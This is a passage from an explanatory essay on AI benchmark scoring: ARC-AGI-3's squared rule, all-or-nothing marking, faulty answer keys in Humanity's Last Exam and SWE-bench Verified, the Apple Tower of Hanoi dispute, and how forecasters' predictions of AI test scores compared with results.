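Models also mistook new games for old ones that looked similar, and inferred how to play from the resemblance. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, and wasted its moves testing whether Breakout's rules applied. Elsewhere, models misidentified games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban.

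The third kind of failure was winning a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ar25 because it correctly identified that objects moved in mirror image. On the second level, it found at move 227 that it could also move the mirror line, but then turned to invented rules about punching holes.

OpenAI's July experiment was partly a response to this analysis. OpenAI found similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and blamed much of it on the harness, which forced the model to work out the game afresh on every move. This explains some failures well, such as when a model discovers a rule at move 227 and then loses it. But it is a poor explanation of others, because better memory wouldn't obviously stop a model from mistaking ls20 for Breakout and might even make the mistake persist.

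OpenAI also studied a later model than the two in the replays, so it didn't test its explanation directly on those two. ARC Prize's evidence is limited too, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official run and the foundation had to use a separate mode that prompted the model to explain itself. With its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. Each side's explanation probably accounts for part of the gap between the models' scores and people's.

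### How ARC-AGI-3 marks a level

ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring rule also lowers the numbers. With *h* for the human baseline and *a* for the AI's moves, the score for a level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, because the foundation thinks half marks would be too generous. The 1% for taking ten times as many can't actually occur in official runs, because ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times as many moves as the human baseline. The lowest score for a finished level is therefore 4%, and anything slower gets zero.

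Later levels also count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, so the first is worth only 1/21 of the total. Suppose a model plays 55 such games, finishes only the first level in 12 of them, and takes twice as many moves as a person. Its score is

$$\frac{12}{55}\times\frac{1}{21}\times 25\%\approx 0.26\%$$

which happens to be GPT-5.4's score at launch. Without the squaring it would be 0.52%, and with no penalty for extra moves it would be 1.04%. The rule made a terrible result look worse, but a kinder rule wouldn't have made it a good one.

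At launch, *h*, the human side of the ratio, came from the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the foundation switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level could make up for a lapse on another. The foundation said this would add about half a percentage point to scores.

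The median still includes only the players who finished the level, which makes "100%" a demanding standard that the average tester didn't meet. A forum writer, momom2, is right about this but too harsh in calling the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked a measure to get the result they wanted. The foundation published both the rule and the data.

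Scores from before and after April are therefore not strictly comparable. Fox and colleagues rescored an early public result of 36.1% under the new rule and got 39.0%. The change is tiny for scores near zero. If the median player needed 1.5 times as many moves as the second-best, a score of 0.37% could rise by a factor of at most 2.25, to 0.83%.

Other things changed as well. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20% in the April paper, and a more lenient rule can't lower the score of the same run, so ARC Prize must have altered something else or run the model again. ARC Prize also changed the prompt. At launch it told models that their reply would carry over to the next turn, and by September it explicitly invited them to include anything they wanted to remember. The new wording may have helped later models somewhat, but it can't plausibly account for a rise from under 1% to 62.7%.

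Small differences between official scores are less reliable, because ARC Prize's policy is to test each model once rather than average several runs. The policy also says the public games are harder than the private ones used for official scores, but the April paper says the opposite, so public scores are a weak basis for estimating private ones.

### When one mistake spoils everything

Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a task has *n* steps, the AI gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is

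$$P=p^n$$

With 50 steps, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 61%. Here is what happens if the error rate simply halves each year:

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 73% |

All-or-nothing marking can therefore hide steady progress, much like a floor effect. Real systems are more complicated, since a good agent corrects some of its mistakes, while a bad one carries them into later work.

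The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps often came from how the tasks were scored. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for getting some digits of a sum right, scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the sudden jumps reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

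This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until their prediction improved past a certain point, even under smoother scoring rules. The dispute has shifted from whether the jumps are real to whether anyone can predict them.

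When AI scores zero on a test, partial credit can show whether it is improving. A rising share of correct steps means the AI is making progress that the score doesn't register. If that share is also flat, the zero is better evidence that the AI is missing something. An all-or-nothing score can still be the right way to judge usefulness, because a customer has little use for a tax return with 45 of its 50 entries correct.

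### Wrong answer keys

An AI sometimes loses points for a correct answer because the official answer is wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and it probably isn't a gas. The exam's creators later did their own check and put the figure at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer.

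The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The exam's filter made this worse, because it kept questions that every model got wrong, and models are very likely to be marked wrong when the official answer is itself wrong. Nearly one in five submissions passed the filter. If faulty questions always passed, they would make up more than a quarter of the questions that passed even if only 5% of submissions were faulty.

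Faulty answers matter much less for low scores than for high ones. If a share *e* of the official answers is wrong and the AI never happens to match them, then

$$\text{score on sound questions}=\frac{\text{reported score}}{1-e}$$

If *e* were 18% across the whole exam, the 8.3% that OpenAI's o1 scored at launch would become 10%, and the February 2026 record of 48.4% would become 59%. Errors of this kind can't explain a score near zero, but they can make progress seem to stop near the top.

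That happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human experts had checked. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. A perfect programmer might therefore have scored only about 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%.

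In one problem, the automatic check looked for a function called get_annotation, a name the instructions never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used any other name. In another, the instructions described one bug and the check tested for three.

The audit also found that the test overstated what models could do on some problems, as well as understating it on others. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail it had learned from the software's published release notes.

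### Apple's puzzles

A 2025 dispute involved nearly all of these problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

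The models did well on small puzzles but failed every time beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the models weren't really reasoning.

Alex Lawsen answered with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The models had to write out every move, and the list for the largest towers exceeded their output limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping because the list was too long. When asked instead for a program that would print the moves, they could solve towers of 15 discs. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because the rules make it impossible for six or more pairs of people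 to cross in a boat that holds three. Apple counted the models' failures on these puzzles as failures of reasoning.

Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its objection about impossible puzzles is correct. Its objection about output limits is only partly correct, because the models began to fail at around eight to ten discs, and even the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs fit within the limits. All-or-nothing marking explains more of these failures. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve eight discs about 8% of the time and ten discs almost never.

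Gary Marcus, one of the critics of METR's graph, replied that computers have solved the Tower of Hanoi since the 1950s and that a system that can't reliably carry out a known procedure isn't AGI. That is a fair claim about the models of 2025. Apple also had one result that none of the objections address. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that took 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing puzzle that took 11.

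*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the experiments. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when they could solve it a few moves at a time and the output limit no longer applied. They did solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but these puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because with a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across in turn.

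In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave a language model the strategy for a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, asked for one move at a time, and had several copies of the model vote on each move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Apple had found a real weakness in models that work through a long procedure in one go. Five months later, a better harness overcame that weakness on this puzzle, using a small model that was already on sale when Apple's paper came out.

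## What forecasters inferred from low scores

Since 2021, several organizations have asked people to predict AI's scores on hard tests and later compared the predictions with the results. These comparisons help show whether people who see a low score tend to underestimate future progress.

### MATH at 6.9%

The earliest of these forecasters used a test called MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes it as 12,500 problems from high-school maths competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. A computer compares the final answer to each problem with the official one.

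The best model of early 2021 scored 6.9%. Computer science students who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. The test's creators found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and they warned that if this continued, bigger models alone would not be enough. At least one person told them the test was pointless because AI was so far from solving it.

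Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist whose group made MATH, also expected it to stay hard for some time. In August 2021 he asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, to estimate the best score as of the middle of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected 52% by 2025, which amazed him. He wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%.

| Year | Forecast from August 2021 | Result |
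|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | about 90% |
| 2025 | 52% | over 97%, on a 500-problem subset |

Google announced the 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due. Forecasters had expected a rise of that size to take about four years.

Forecasters had expected the odds, meaning the share of correct answers divided by the share of incorrect ones, to roughly double each year. The odds rose nearly 14-fold in the first year and a little more than doubled in the second. Most of the error by 2023 therefore came from the first-year jump, which nobody could have inferred from a score of 6.9%.

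The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money for four years of MATH predictions came to only about $80 each. But Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the score for 2026. Even for that year, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

People had tried very few models on MATH by 2021, which is a better excuse for the forecasters but was also a reason to give a wider range than they did. They could also have looked at earlier tests. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

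The contest also covered MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced this benchmark, which has 57 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary to professional level. Random guessing scores 25%, online workers scored 34.5%, and experts would score an estimated 89.8% in their own subjects. The best model's score was 44% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 57.1% by June 2022, and it reached 67.5%.

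MMLU had no floor effect, so a low starting score can't fully explain why forecasters underestimated progress on it. They also underestimated language models in general, but they slightly overestimated how well AI would do on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate tampering.

Forecasts improved a year later. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023, and both results fell comfortably within his ranges. The pooled forecast from the website Metaculus did slightly better. Steinhardt had listed changes that might raise the MATH score and estimated how many points each would add, and most of those changes happened. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but again far underestimated the MMLU score, which reached 86.4% with GPT-4.

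By then MATH scores were in the middle of the range, where progress is easier to measure. Forecasters had also just watched the score jump by more than 40 points, which probably made them bolder. It's hard to tell which helped more.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on AI and other fields, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

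| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models helped with all four of these outcomes, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at 1 in 500. If they always occurred together, the chance would be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

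Some people were forecasting from an old score on the MATH benchmark. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% in 2024. Google's 50.3% came out while that round was under way, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably afterwards.

The participants weren't pessimistic about all technology. For example, they expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they actually were.

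Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that extended the existing trend and one that assumed nothing would change. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore weak evidence that either rule would work for AI tests, where assuming no change would have led to very large errors.

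### The people who saw 2% and the people who saw 24%

In late 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey about AI in 2025, which drew 421 forecasters. One question was about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The record was 2% when the survey opened, and the survey stayed open after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%.

Comparing forecasts made before and after o3 comes close to an experiment on how a low score affects forecasters. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 had already beaten the median pre-o3 forecast when 2025 began. The final result was 40.7%. Epoch AI puts the pre-o3 median about 30 points below that and the later median about 10 points above it.

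Forecasters who saw a score of 2% expected far too little progress, and those who saw 24% expected somewhat too much. The two groups weren't randomly assigned, and the later group, which saw 24%, also knew that a new kind of model had just come out.

The combined results hide this difference:

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
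| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The 40% forecast for FrontierMath looks very accurate because forecasters' errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. About a third of them had answered before o3 and two-thirds after it.

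### Reasoning from difficulty and reasoning from trends

On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, Epoch AI found that forecasters who explained their numbers tended to remark on how hard the test was without extending the trend in scores. Epoch couldn't see how they got from "hard" to a particular percentage. Other forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

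People disagreed about OSWorld much as they did about missing abilities. Optimists thought its tasks were ordinary engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. Pessimists thought the tasks required a model to understand what was on a screen, which language models did badly. But a model can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, so the pessimists may have identified a real weakness but overestimated how much OSWorld depended on it.

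Forecasters also erred by extrapolating from trends. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and the median forecast was seven points too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar miss, a forecast of 85% for mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's later audit suggested that a perfect programmer might get only about 84%, so the test itself may explain part of the overshoot. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest Epoch thinks is possible.

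Reasoning from difficulty can also produce a high forecast. Epoch's analyst had thought a score of 75% on FrontierMath was reasonable for 2025, because three-quarters of its problems were at graduate level or below and models seemed likely to solve most of those. But the official difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

The best forecasters probably used the trend as a starting point and considered what the questions require to help judge where it might not continue.

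### What a panel of prominent experts expected

Most of the AI Digest forecasters had heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts, including leading AI scientists, economists and policy specialists.

In mid-2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert expected 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The 2025 forecast was about 10 points too low, and Claude Fable 5 passed the 2030 forecast four and a half years early by scoring 87% in June 2026. Epoch had corrected many faulty problems by then, which helped raise the score, but the forecast would have been much too low anyway.

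One mathematician on the panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". Others with low forecasts said that suitable training data was scarce, or that companies had little reason to care about the test. People with high forecasts often cited MATH, where scores had risen from 7% to about 90% in three years.

Some people with low forecasts thought that the fastest progress was over and that scores were approaching the flat top of an S-curve. But a symmetrical S-curve is steepest halfway up, so if progress had already passed its fastest point by the time scores reached 19%, scores would level off below 38%. These forecasters would have needed a reason to expect such a low ceiling.

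The panel made a similar forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The improvement was less dramatic than it sounds. According to a reader's comment on the results, GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, but three between them. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six.

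In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. AI had covered most of the expected rise with more than seven months of the year left, even though the forecasters had a well-known trend to extend. Extending a trend can produce too low a forecast. For example, the trend across many tests in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would have underestimated the latest year's progress.

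### Whether low scores made the forecasts worse

If low scores are especially misleading, forecasts should have been worst for the tests on which AI started lowest. The next table compares forecast and actual scores on language-model tests scored as percentages. The last column converts both scores to odds and divides the actual by the forecast, so a figure above 1 means AI did better than forecast.

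| Test | Score forecasters saw | Forecast | Result | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | about 11% | 40.7% | 5.6 |
| MATH, for 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | about 7% | 14% | 33% | 3.1 |
| FrontierMath, expert panel | 19% | 31% | 40.7% | 1.5 |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | about 50% | 40.7% | 0.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
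| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| MMLU, for 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |

The three largest underestimates are for the three lowest starting scores. This is some evidence that people underestimate language models even more than usual when they see a score near zero.

This evidence is thin, though. FrontierMath appears three times, and the result for LiveCodeBench Pro depends on a handful of problems. All three low-scoring tests also cover maths or programming, where a computer can check the answer and AI has improved fastest. None of the tests forecast in these contests stayed near zero for years afterwards, so the table can't show how often a pessimist would have been right. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the wider record, where many observations come from a few sources.

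The forecasting record is different for other periods and subjects. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI forecasting questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. *Personal forecasting retrospective* uses that result to caution against changing one's views much because of MATH and MMLU. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing and underestimated progress in language.

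### From test scores to dates

Predicting test results accurately doesn't seem to make people right about when human-level AI will arrive, or at least nobody can show yet that it does. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey expected human-level AI in 2030 and was roughly right about most of the tests. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says this would "naively" suggest that AI is on track to reach human level in 2030. But it reports that people who expected human-level AI later predicted the test results about equally well. In Epoch's analysis, those people did very slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference.

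Forecasters who expected human-level AI sooner tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, but the link is too weak for one year's scores to show whose date is better. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to a global catastrophe by 2100.

Test scores can also lag behind other signs of progress, such as revenue. Forecasters who expected rapid progress still underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Patel has argued that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the slower rate pessimists predict. Epoch thinks the revenue figures may be a counterexample. They show that customers found more uses for AI than forecasters expected, though a company can earn a great deal from AI that is far from human-level.

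In the expert panel's forecasts, the date of AGI depends heavily on what happens after a test is solved. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The panel defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms very good professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert's midpoint estimate for the date was 2050.

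Suppose AI manages the eight-hour tasks in 2027, three years early. Someone who thinks the surprise was only about software tasks might move the AGI date three years earlier too, to 2047. Someone else might conclude that everything is happening four times as fast as expected, because a four-year wait took one year. The 24-year wait for AGI would then shrink to six years, putting it in 2032.

Both people would have made the same forecast and seen the same result, but they would now disagree by 15 years. The same choice arises when a test goes unsolved for longer than expected, because the delay may be specific to that test or may extend to everything else AI has yet to learn. The forecasting contests can't show which way to adjust the date for human-level AI, because they have only scored predictions about the tests.
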